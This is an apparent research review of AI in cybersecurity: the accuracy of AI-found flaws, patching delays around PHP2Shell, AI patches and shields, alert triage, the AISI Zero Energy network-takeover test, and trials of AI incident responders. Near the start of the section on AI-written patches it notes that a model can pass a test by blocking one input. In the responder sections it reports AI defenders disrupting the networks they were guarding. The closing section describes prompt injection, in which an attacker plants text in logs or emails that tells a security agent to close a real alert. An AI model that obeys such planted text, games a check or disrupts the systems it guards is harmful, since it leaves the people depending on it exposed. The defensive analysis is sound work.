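The best published figures on accuracy come from Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. Anthropic gives the totals for findings that were real and for those that kept their rating. We calculated the other rows of the table by subtraction.

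| Result of the check | Findings | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

Of the checked findings, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated. If that 62.4% holds for all 6,202 findings, about 3,870 of them are serious flaws (6,202 × 0.624). Anthropic rounds this to "nearly 3,900".

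The calculation assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings are as good as the checked ones. Anthropic's update doesn't explain how the firms chose which findings to check. If they started with the most convincing, the rest will be worse. If only 31.2% of the unchecked findings deserved their rating, half the rate among the checked ones, the total would be 1,094 + 1,388, or about 2,480. But the estimate also leaves out any serious flaws among the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low. Underrating does happen, as with the 30 Firefox issues that turned out to be worse than people had thought.

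The people who maintain the software agreed less with Claude's severity ratings than the security firms did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. Of the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

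This doesn't contradict the 62.4%, because the findings and the raters were different. The maintainers can have agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings (51.3 ÷ 91.5). The security firms agreed with 69%, counting only the findings they accepted as real (1,094 of 1,587). This is the fairer comparison because maintainers probably rate few findings that they reject. Applying the maintainers' 56% to the real flaws among the 6,202 gives at most about 3,150 serious ones.

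It is harder to tell who is right about a particular flaw. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they may underestimate what a skilled attacker could do. Garrity suspects the model makes a generic judgement because nobody with expertise in severity wrote its instructions. He couldn't test this, since the ledger doesn't include the component scores behind each rating.

Garrity also doubts Anthropic's more recent claim that 91.4% of its findings are real. The ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones, but this is weak evidence against the claim because withdrawing a mistaken report can take minutes, while fixing a real flaw can take weeks. Most of the reported findings were still waiting for an outcome, so the ratio will mean more once maintainers have dealt with them.

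### Why curl got so much less out of it

Claude Mythos Preview's most clearly disappointing results were on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where it produced five findings. According to Garrity, who cites an account by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, three were false positives, one was a bug that didn't affect security, and one was a confirmed vulnerability.

Bad luck doesn't explain the result very well, even with only five reports. If each report independently had a 90.6% chance of being real, the chance of getting one or none out of five would be less than one in a thousand. Something about curl, or about how those reports reached its developers, must have differed from the average.

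A likely reason is that curl has few flaws left, because its developers and many outsiders have searched it so thoroughly. When a program has fewer flaws, a larger share of a tool's reports are false. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tool examines 1,000 places in a program, detects 90% of the real flaws and wrongly flags 1% of the places without flaws. In a program with 100 flaws, it produces 90 correct reports and 9 false ones, so 91% are real. With the same detection and error rates, it produces about 3 correct reports and 10 false ones in a program with 3 flaws, so only about a fifth are real.

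A single accuracy figure for a model is therefore misleading without a description of the code it was tested on. The share of false positives should also rise as defenders clean up their software, even if the tools don't get worse, and people working on the best-maintained projects will notice this first.

### The argument over undisclosed data

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found "something fishy" in the data. He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release the details. He also called untrue the common belief that Claude Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. One of his readers replied that Schneier couldn't know this either without the missing data.

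Anthropic has a good reason to withhold some of it, because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The industry's convention is to wait up to 90 days after discovery. But this doesn't justify withholding how the firms chose the 1,752 findings or how many false positives came from each project, since neither would help an attacker much. Garrity later found a mismatch in Anthropic's public records, with 70 entries in its separate list of CVEs and 82 in the main ledger. Outsiders could more easily trust the totals if they could reconcile them.

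The evidence on whether Claude Mythos Preview is better than other models is mixed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws with it, more than ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6, but Mozilla had also built a much better search system in between. Cloudflare made a closer comparison by running several models in the same system. It reports that the others found a fair number of the same bugs but tended to stop before showing that an attacker could use them. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one working exploit. So Schneier may be partly right about finding flaws, but Mythos Preview does seem better at proving that they can be exploited. Cloudflare didn't publish counts, so it is unknown how many flaws only one of the models could find.

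### What research would help

False positives burden maintainers, who may need hours to establish that a plausible report is wrong, while anyone can ask a model for flaws with almost no effort. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) has security engineers review AI findings before maintainers see them. That protects maintainers but moves the work to security engineers, who are also scarce. Systems that reject their own mistakes would be better. Cloudflare found that a second agent with a different model and prompt caught much more noise than an agent checking its own work. It also found that models reason better when asked separately whether code is faulty and whether an attacker can reach the fault. Researchers could measure how much each of these steps contributes.

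Tests should measure missed flaws as well as false positives, because a system can avoid false positives by reporting very little. Cloudflare deliberately sets its own system to report too much. Planting flaws in the test software, as DARPA's contest did, lets researchers count both kinds of error. Tests should also include software that experts have already searched hard, since curl's experience suggests that a tool can do well on average and still waste the time of the most careful developers.

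Better severity ratings would help any team that can't fix everything at once. OpenAI's specialised training made GPT-5.6-Cyber better at judging severity, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, but the model did worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol at open-ended searches for flaws. A team might therefore use one model to find flaws and another to rate them. Building an exploit is the most convincing way to show that a flaw is serious, but an attacker could steal the exploit. Checking whether outside input can reach the flaw is less risky and still shows much of how serious it is.

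Rating flaws may not be worth so much effort, since Mozilla's staff have more time to find and fix flaws when they skip the exploits. That works for an organisation that could draw on more than 100 people to write fixes and keep Firefox's release on track. A volunteer who maintains a library at weekends has to choose which flaw to fix first, and could choose the wrong one because of a wrong rating.

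The least developed area is flaws that no automatic test can confirm. Mistakes in permission checks are hard to test for without a reliable statement of who may do what. A model could draft one from the program's documents and code, much as Cloudflare's first agent writes down which parts trust which, and the developers could correct it. Software could then test the program against these rules whenever someone changes the code. But the model might copy an existing mistake into the rules, in which case the flawed code would pass the test. Researchers could measure how often this happens by removing permission checks from real programs and seeing whether the drafted rules still require them.

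## Getting flaws fixed and the fixes installed

AI has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that progress on software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, report and patch them.

### From a report to a protected user

Someone first has to reproduce the flaw to confirm it, and judge how serious it is. They report it privately to the software's maintainers, who write a patch and test that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. The maintainers then release the patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

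The programming language PHP runs some 70% of websites, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026). In October 2026 its developers released an emergency fix for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of them to 2024, when a developer fixing a different problem noticed the first signs of it. Nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The team worked by consensus and struggled to choose, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

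Outside auditors then showed how serious the flaw was. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 and reported 12 days later, on 11 August, that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Releasing a fix took another 71 days, although the Foundation's security staff made it their top priority. Developers proposed the fix on 25 September, finished it on 18 October and released it on 21 October, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026).

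The same small team also has to read every other report it receives. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) counts 15 CVEs published between July and mid-October, and 106 reports closed because they were duplicates, did not reproduce or did not describe a vulnerability. Ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. The team uses AI to check reports and to group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch.

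Release and installation also add delays. Many projects rely on the code-hosting site GitHub for their CVE numbers, and Daubois reports that some of GitHub's reviews now take weeks. Most website owners get PHP from a hosting company or a Linux distributor, which has to package the fix first. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), after the October release, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed version and how to tell whether they had it.

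A released patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. This puts people who haven't installed the patch in more danger than before. AI speeds up these attacks, since models such as GPT-6 Cyber can already turn many known flaws into working exploits. By convention, people who report a flaw withhold its details until about 45 days after the patch, but an attacker who can read the patch may not need them.

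Maintainers could keep a flaw secret for longer, but only until somebody else finds it. OpenAI reported the cause of the PHP flaw on the same day as Calif. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes how the security company Chainguard heard that something was coming in PHP, then found the flaw in one night in October with a basic prompt to an AI model. If several defenders can find the same flaw this easily, attackers with similar tools probably can too, so each week spent on the patch is riskier than it used to be.

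### What happened to the Glasswing findings

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. As of 22 May 2026, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source maintainers. The maintainers had patched 75 of them, and 65 of those had public advisories. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity.

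Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of patches. First, most reports were recent, and maintainers were still within the usual 90-day disclosure window. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches and probably misses some. Third, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

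Anthropic also says that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. Since there are so few patches, that average probably covers only the flaws that already have one. If so, it leaves out the slowest repairs and will rise as maintainers finish them.

In September, Garrity counted 26,153 findings of every severity. Only 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 202 as fixed, 2,096 as reported but not confirmed fixed, and 191 as not yet reported. The remaining 247 were withdrawn or duplicates. Anthropic's dashboard, however, listed 421 fixes. The table shows these counts separately, with shares that we calculated.

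| Date | What the total includes | Total | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14.2% |
| September | Reported ledger entries of any severity, without withdrawn ones and duplicates | 2,298 | 202 | 8.8% |
| September | All ledger entries | 2,736 | 202 | 7.4% |
| September | All findings, with the ledger's count of fixes | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
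| September | All findings, with the dashboard's count of fixes | 26,153 | 421 | 1.6% |

Most of the 26,153 findings had never reached maintainers, and some of those will turn out to be false, so the drop from 14.2% to 0.8% doesn't mean that maintainers got slower. The 8.8% figure is closer to the maintainers' own record, but it includes minor flaws that they may sensibly leave for later.

The ledger and the dashboard disagree, which matters for Anthropic's first explanation. By September, the 90 days had run out for all 530 flaws. Even if all the recorded fixes were for these flaws, maintainers had patched only 38% of them (202 ÷ 530) by the ledger's count, or 79% by the dashboard's. If the ledger is right, most of the serious flaws were still open after the deadline, so the early count was not the whole problem. Garrity found that Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, which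 may account for part of the gap between the two counts.

According to Anthropic's ledger, human review is the slowest step on the company's side. The wait wastes some of the work, since 18 findings already had a patch by the time Anthropic reported them.

Companies that fix their own code can move faster, because they don't have to go through volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the tool had found, so the 2,100 figure can't go in the table.

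### Patches written by AI

If maintainers' time is scarce, sending them a working patch with the report would help. Models can write patches, but someone has to check them. The check should rerun the test that triggered the flaw and also try other routes to the same mistake, because a model can pass the original test by blocking that one input without fixing the underlying mistake. The program's ordinary tests should also still pass, though they only cover what somebody thought of testing. A person who knows the code then has to judge whether the patch fits the rest of the program.

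OpenAI built a system along these lines for its own services, called the Defense Factory, and describes it in *The defender's window is closing*. Agents list the company's systems and the team that owns each one, then search for flaws. They try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the service, which the system builds for one run and then discards. They send confirmed flaws to the right team and write patches. They test each patch on a running copy to check that the flaw is gone and the service still behaves normally. People review consequential changes before deployment.

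The system grew out of a sprint involving more than 250 people. Of the findings, 37% were duplicates, and agents reproduced 19.5% in a running service. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, generated all the patches, and OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of the fixes. That rate is a good result for stability but weaker evidence of security, because engineers roll back a fix when they notice it causing trouble, and a patch that only partly fixes a flaw may not cause any.

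OpenAI also found that some fixes had been added to the code but not installed on every machine, so it tested services again after deployment. Any organisation that counts a flaw as fixed once the patch is in the code will overstate how well protected it is.

Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme with the security firm Trail of Bits, leaves maintainers in charge because open-source projects can't hand their releases over to a company's agents. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that 1,885 issues were identified in 65 projects, and that 661 patches were written and tested. Maintainers accepted 458 of the patches (69%), which is equal to 24% of the number of issues.

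The 69% is encouraging, because maintainers have good reason to turn down poor work. It also suggests that a flaw is more likely to be fixed when the report includes a tested patch. But comparing the totals from Patch the Planet and Glasswing can't confirm this, because they covered different projects and counted different things. For a fair test, researchers could send reports to the same group of maintainers, choose at random which reports include a patch, and measure how long each flaw takes to reach a fixed release. They should also count the patches that later need correcting.

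### Shielding a machine until the patch arrives

An operator may take days or weeks to test and install even a perfect patch. In November 2026, OpenAI and the networking company Cisco released Shirudo, a free tool to protect Linux systems during that gap. It applies small programs called shields, each of which blocks the particular behaviour an exploit needs. Switching off the risky operation altogether could take the service down, because normal requests may use it too (Zorz, 2026, *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo*).

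The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes an agent that starts from a newly found or newly announced flaw, reproduces the exploit and writes a shield. Most shields use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, restricted programs inside the core of the operating system without a restart. The operator can watch what a proposed shield would do before letting it block anything. Each machine checks the shield's signature before loading it, and the shield is retired once the real patch is in place. According to Isovalent's *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo*, a shield can also replace faulty code in a running program with fixed code.

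The only evidence so far comes from one controlled test that the builders ran themselves. Codex wrote a shield against Java4Shell, a flaw in the Java programming language, and the team attached it to a running search service. The shield rejected the exploit and the service kept working. This shows that the idea can work, but we don't know how often a shield would miss a variation of the attack or turn away a genuine customer. Researchers could find out by writing shields for a large set of old flaws and testing them against attacks and recorded traffic.

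Operators also have to prepare their machines for Shirudo in advance. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Cisco and OpenAI test Shirudo, an AI-assisted shield for Linux* (2026) notes that Shirudo is still pre-release, and that using it in production requires a modified Linux kernel and a particular security chip. An operator who first hears of it during an attack may find that the exposed machines can't run it. The organisations that patch most slowly are probably also the least likely to have prepared.

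Cisco and OpenAI hope to publish tested shields together with announcements of new flaws, so that one team's work protects everyone. A published shield would give attackers clues about the flaw, as a patch does. Publishing it could still be worthwhile if operators can approve a shield much faster than a patch, say in an hour instead of a week, but the builders haven't released timings for the whole process.

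### Removing whole classes of flaw

Patches fix flaws one at a time, while developers keep adding new flaws of the same kinds. Some kinds can be ruled out altogether, such as the memory errors that C and C++ allow. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects ordinary code that could use memory after releasing it, and a program stops if it tries to write past the end of the memory set aside for its data.

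Rewriting decades of C by hand would take far too long. In 2024 DARPA announced TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust"), a programme to automate the work and produce code like that of a skilled Rust programmer. A line-by-line translation isn't enough, because C code often doesn't state how large a piece of memory is or which part of the program should release it, and the translator has to work this out. If it can't, it can mark the passage "unsafe", which allows operations that Rust's compiler can't check, so much of the old danger remains.

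Developers can check a translation by giving the old and new programs the same inputs and comparing what they do. The two should differ only where the old program mishandled memory. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions share, such as a missing permission check carried over into Rust.

Developers can sometimes remove a class of flaw without switching programming languages. PHP used to abandon whatever it was doing when a request reached its memory limit, which could leave half-built data for other code to use. Since the October fix, PHP finishes the current step and stops at a safe point. Daubois explains that the fix touched 390 files because the old rule affected every part of the code that asks for memory. Such changes prevent more than one exploit, but they're slow to write and hard to test, which is partly why PHP's developers had put this one off.

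Mathematical proof can also rule out mistakes in a program's logic. Developers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the code always does it. A small, well-tested program checks every step of the proof. Even an unreliable AI can write these proofs, because a sound checker rejects any wrong one and only computing time is wasted. AI could also replace much of the expert labour that made seL4 so expensive to verify, making the method affordable for much more software.

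The specification then becomes the weak point. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return a list in the right order, but someone forgets to require that the list contain the original items. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept a correct proof that it does. Similarly, a proof could confirm that a clinic's website follows its access rules even if those rules let every patient see every record. People have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want. AI can help by writing programs that satisfy it in unexpected ways.

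A proof also covers only the code and conditions it describes. The seL4 proof, for example, assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. An attacker can still get in through unverified code running beside the verified program, a bad configuration, or a stolen password. If the specification doesn't mention timing, the program can also leak secrets through how long it takes to answer. For these reasons, verification makes most sense for small components that many programs rely on and that rarely change, such as cryptography libraries and the code that keeps programs apart.

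### When haste goes wrong

In October 2026, a planned release of fixes for PHP turned into a race. Close to 100 vendors were secretly preparing fixed versions to publish together. On 20 October, two days before the planned date, news of the flaws spread on social media, and PHP moved the release up to 21 October. Chainguard published fixed versions at 07:41 UTC that day, more than six hours before everyone else.

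Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, gave reports of real attacks as one reason. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working attack. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so Chainguard's standard would justify breaking any embargo. But Chainguard had seen how easy the flaw was to find, and people were already discussing it widely online. The six-hour head start helped people who used Chainguard's versions, but it also gave attackers a fix to study while other distributors were still packaging theirs.

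Bad advice also spread in the rush. Daubois found that the most widely repeated stopgap, a change to one setting, applied to only one of the two flaws, so people who relied on it may have wrongly thought they were safe. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that hundreds of websites went offline as companies and governments took precautions.

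The attacks turned out smaller than many had feared. Amazon recorded an attempt on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the release, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after it. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes the security firm Dream, which found signs of an AI-assisted campaign that had taken control of 25 servers by combining a PHP flaw with a second flaw. Whittaker judged at the end of October that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. Fast patching probably helped, but nobody can say how much, because the exploit was also hard to use on busy servers.

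PHP's developers left a third, related flaw for a routine release because it needed a very unlikely combination of settings, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*. In a later release PHP fixed 17 more flaws, seven of them critical, and PeRu reports in *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* that an attack named phpAfterShell gets around the October patch. The developers had worked on that patch for weeks, so losing one day of preparation is unlikely to explain why it was incomplete.

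Patches can also break the systems they protect. In November 2026 the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the hurried patching of flaws that AI had found, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026). Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages within the same week, but the director's explanation does not cover them. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

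How long an operator should test a patch depends on the risk of a break-in during testing and the risk that the untested patch causes an outage. Suppose a break-in would cost a company $1 million, and each day without the patch carries a 0.1% chance of one. Waiting then costs $1,000 a day on average. If the untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $200,000 outage, installing it immediately costs $4,000 on average. Three days of testing cost $3,000, so they're worthwhile if they reliably catch the problem. If attackers start scanning for the flaw and the daily chance of a break-in rises to 1%, the same three days cost $30,000, and the company should install the patch immediately.

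AI raises the risk of each day's delay in installing a patch, because it helps attackers turn patches into exploits. Defenders can test patches faster, for example by having agents build a copy of the service and try the patch on it overnight. They can also install the patch on a few machines first and continue only if those keep working, which limits the damage from a bad patch without leaving every machine exposed until testing is finished.

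## Detecting and stopping intrusions

Attackers can get into an organisation that installs every patch on time, by exploiting an unreported flaw or logging in with a stolen password. The defender then has to notice the intruder and stop them before they reach anything valuable. There is often time to do this, because an intruder usually arrives on an unimportant machine and has to explore the network and move to other machines. This activity can leave traces in the logs.

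### Signatures, unusual behaviour and decoys

The simplest detectors look for signatures, which are descriptions of things attackers have done before, such as running a particular malicious program or trying hundreds of passwords on one account. Signatures are quick to check, but they miss attacks that nobody has described yet. They can also match legitimate work, such as an administrator running commands remotely on many machines.

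Other detectors learn what is normal on a network and report departures from it. If an accountant's computer contacts every other machine in the building at three in the morning, such a detector can raise an alert even if the program responsible is new. But legitimate activity, such as an audit or a new employee's work, can also look abnormal at first.

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake server, file or password that nobody has a reason to use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has trialled decoys with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers, with positive results so far, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*. A badly configured decoy can miss threats or even help an attacker get in, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* points out. Nine in ten organisations prefer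 to keep their decoys secret. That may be a mistake, because there is some evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company uses decoys.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, 20 of which belong to an attack. Its detector flags 95% of malicious events and one in a thousand harmless ones. Despite this apparent accuracy, it produces 19 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs more than 200 full-time analysts.

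This is the base-rate problem, which also affects flaw-finding tools when a program has few flaws left. For alerts, the formula is:

share real = (malicious events × detection rate) ÷ (malicious events × detection rate + harmless events × false positive rate)

The company could make the detector stricter, so that it flags only one in 100,000 harmless events but only half of the malicious ones. Or it could keep the original detector and have an AI system investigate every alert. Suppose the AI closes 99% of the false alerts and passes on 95% of the real ones.

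| Set-up | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 19 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 1,670 |
| Stricter detector | 10 | 100 | 9% | 18 |
| Original detector, then AI | 18 | 100 | 15% | 20 |

The stricter detector may be good enough, since one alert can expose a whole attack. But an intruder who avoids one alert may avoid the rest for the same reason, so the detector might flag nearly every event in one attack and none in the next. AI investigation keeps more of the real alerts than the stricter detector does, for about the same amount of human work. Decoys largely avoid false alarms, because very few harmless events involve them.

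### What AI adds to an investigation

Analysts often have time to investigate only some of their alerts, as *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) explains. An AI agent can do the routine work. If an alert reports an odd command on a payroll computer, the agent can search the logs for who was logged in, whether the same command ran elsewhere and what happened next. It then closes the alert or passes it to a person with the evidence attached. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this task, in which the agent starts from one alert and searches a working log system before deciding. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches the alerts.) Access to logs matters because language models without tools or structured reasoning needed people's help to handle complex incidents in research described by *LLM agents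 security duality* (2026), a survey.

Early results on sorting real alerts from false alarms are good. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested four models on a set of 100 alerts, half of them real, and a set of 35, five of them real. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms and also did well on the real alerts, while the less capable models did worse. Newer models are probably better still.

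These test sets are much too small, and contain too high a proportion of real attacks, to show how a model would perform in practice. Together they have 80 false alarms. A model that classified all 80 correctly could still misclassify almost 4% of false alarms, which would leave people to check up to 370 of the company's 10,000.

Real alerts that the AI closes by mistake are harder to count. In the example, the AI closes about 9,900 alerts a day, and only one of them is real. An analyst who rechecked a random 200 would have a 2% chance of finding it. Security teams could instead stage harmless attacks on their own network and count how many of the resulting alerts the AI closes.

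### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test how well AI models can break into a hardened target. The NCSC helped review its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

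The attacks were cheap. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). At $168 an attempt, even an attacker who succeeds once in a hundred tries pays only $16,800 per success.

But no human or AI team was watching the network's alerts or responding to them, though its machines had automatic protection. The test therefore shows that the models could get past the network's fixed protections, but not whether a security team would have caught them. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't apply to the models as OpenAI offers them to the public. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

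Zorz lists other ways the simulation differed from a real company. One Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. But AISI thinks the model could have done better with a bigger budget or a person steering it.

Fifteen hours is a long time for an intrusion to go unnoticed. Models may also have improved more at breaking in than at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion tasks, up from 51%. If the evasion tasks resemble avoiding a real security team, detection has become more valuable relative to prevention.

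Attackers outside the laboratory have started to use AI agents too. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited new kinds of weakness. Existing detectors should therefore still recognise much of what these attackers do, though stopping them depends on somebody acting on the alerts quickly enough.

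### AI responders under attack

Responding to an intrusion is harder to automate than carrying one out. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that checking alerts and coordinating a response often involve several teams, who have to avoid doing damage themselves. A useful trial of an automatic responder therefore has to measure the disruption the responder causes.

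The best trial of this kind, from Sweden, is *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026). In each of 134 runs, an automated attacker had two hours on a network of 37 virtual machines. In many runs, simulated staff also sent emails and opened files. The defender could shut a machine down or disconnect it from other parts of the network. It was penalized for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine its own actions made less available, and the penalties grew the longer this lasted.

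One defender followed a fixed rule and acted on every alert. Two others were small AI agents, not language models, that had learned by trial and error in a simulation. One of these had trained with false alarms and missed attacks mixed in. Five people experienced in reading logs did the same task. Two of them faced a roaming attacker that chose machines fairly randomly, and three faced a direct attacker that headed for the payroll machine. The table shows the average costs with simulated staff at work.

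| Defender | Roaming attacker: cost of attack | Roaming attacker: cost of disruption | Direct attacker: cost of attack | Direct attacker: cost of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 1,479 | 8,046 |
| AI agent | 1,815 | 12,456 | 1,435 | 11,770 |
| AI agent trained with errors | 3,032 | 5,565 | 1,655 | 4,157 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,141 | 815 |

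Every automated defender reduced the harm from the attacker, but most caused so much disruption that doing nothing would have been better. Only the agent trained with errors beat doing nothing, and only against the roaming attacker. Against the direct attacker, even the human defenders did no better than having no defender (2,956 compared with 2,883, where lower is better). That attacker took over few valuable machines, and the scenario gave availability a high weight. On these figures, the direct attacker would have to do about 3.4 times as much harm, relative to disruption, before the best agent was worth using against it.

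People did best overall because they were much better at ignoring false alarms. The agent trained with errors took no action at 94% of its decision points, compared with 85% for the other AI agent. It was trained with a false alarm rate of 1% for each type of attacker action, but the rate on the test network was 3.3% when staff were at work. Training at the higher rate might help further and would be easy to try.

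Trials with language models have produced faster and sometimes more successful defences, but the results were measured less rigorously. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as both attacker and defender. The defender knew the network and had a 30-minute head start. On a network modelled on two critical organisations, it detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained the attack after 48, before the attacker controlled any machine. On a company network, the defender took about two hours to detect the attacker. The attacker still won, but took 12 hours instead of 4 and controlled 6 machines instead of 11.

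In another test, on a network of 30 machines, the defenders kept the attacker from reaching any of its targets by making every server unreachable, which would also have stopped the company's work. This defence would get a perfect score if only successful attacks were counted.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 more experiments that several of the same researchers ran on the first two networks. The defending AI noticed the attacker in 17 of them, after between 8 minutes and more than two hours. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, while the other network held in all ten, although the attacker reached two of its machines after one defender had stopped early. The networks' design mattered more than which model defended them, since the second network kept its parts well separated. In one run the defender itself caused five incidents by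 making overly aggressive changes, and in others it locked itself out.

Detection rates would probably be lower against a careful human attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker was noisy despite being instructed to be stealthy. Alias Robotics, the company behind both studies, also develops security agents. Most combinations of attacker, defender and network were run only once or twice.

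An AI system can also be slow to plan a response. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) took about 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan, and would take longer on a more complex network. That is quick compared with a 15-hour attack, but too slow if an intruder is already copying files.

### How attackers can defeat or misuse the defender

Attackers can change their behaviour until a detector no longer recognises it. Developers can make a detector harder to deceive, but CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found that doing so often makes it less accurate. Suppose an antivirus program has learned that malicious files usually lack a publisher's name. An attacker can evade it by adding one. The developer can stop the program from using this clue, but it will then miss some of the malicious files that lack a name.

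CSET suggests using several different systems, including some that don't rely on machine learning, because a trick that works on one may fail on another. A language-model agent that gathers evidence from several places may be harder to fool with one altered detail than the pattern-based classifiers CSET studied. Researchers could test this by letting attackers adapt to the agent over many attempts.

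Attackers can also mislead agents through the text they read. To investigate an alert, an agent has to read material the attacker may have written, such as emails and file names. The attacker can hide instructions there, for example a note claiming that the activity is an authorised test and telling the agent to close the alert. Balassone and colleagues mention earlier research in which hidden instructions subverted security agents. A good record against ordinary attacks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do against an attacker who writes text to mislead it. Researchers could add misleading text to the logs in existing benchmarks and measure how many more real alerts the agent closes. One possible precaution is to separate the agent that reads the logs from the one that can act, and let the first send the second only fixed items, such as a machine's name and a type of alert.

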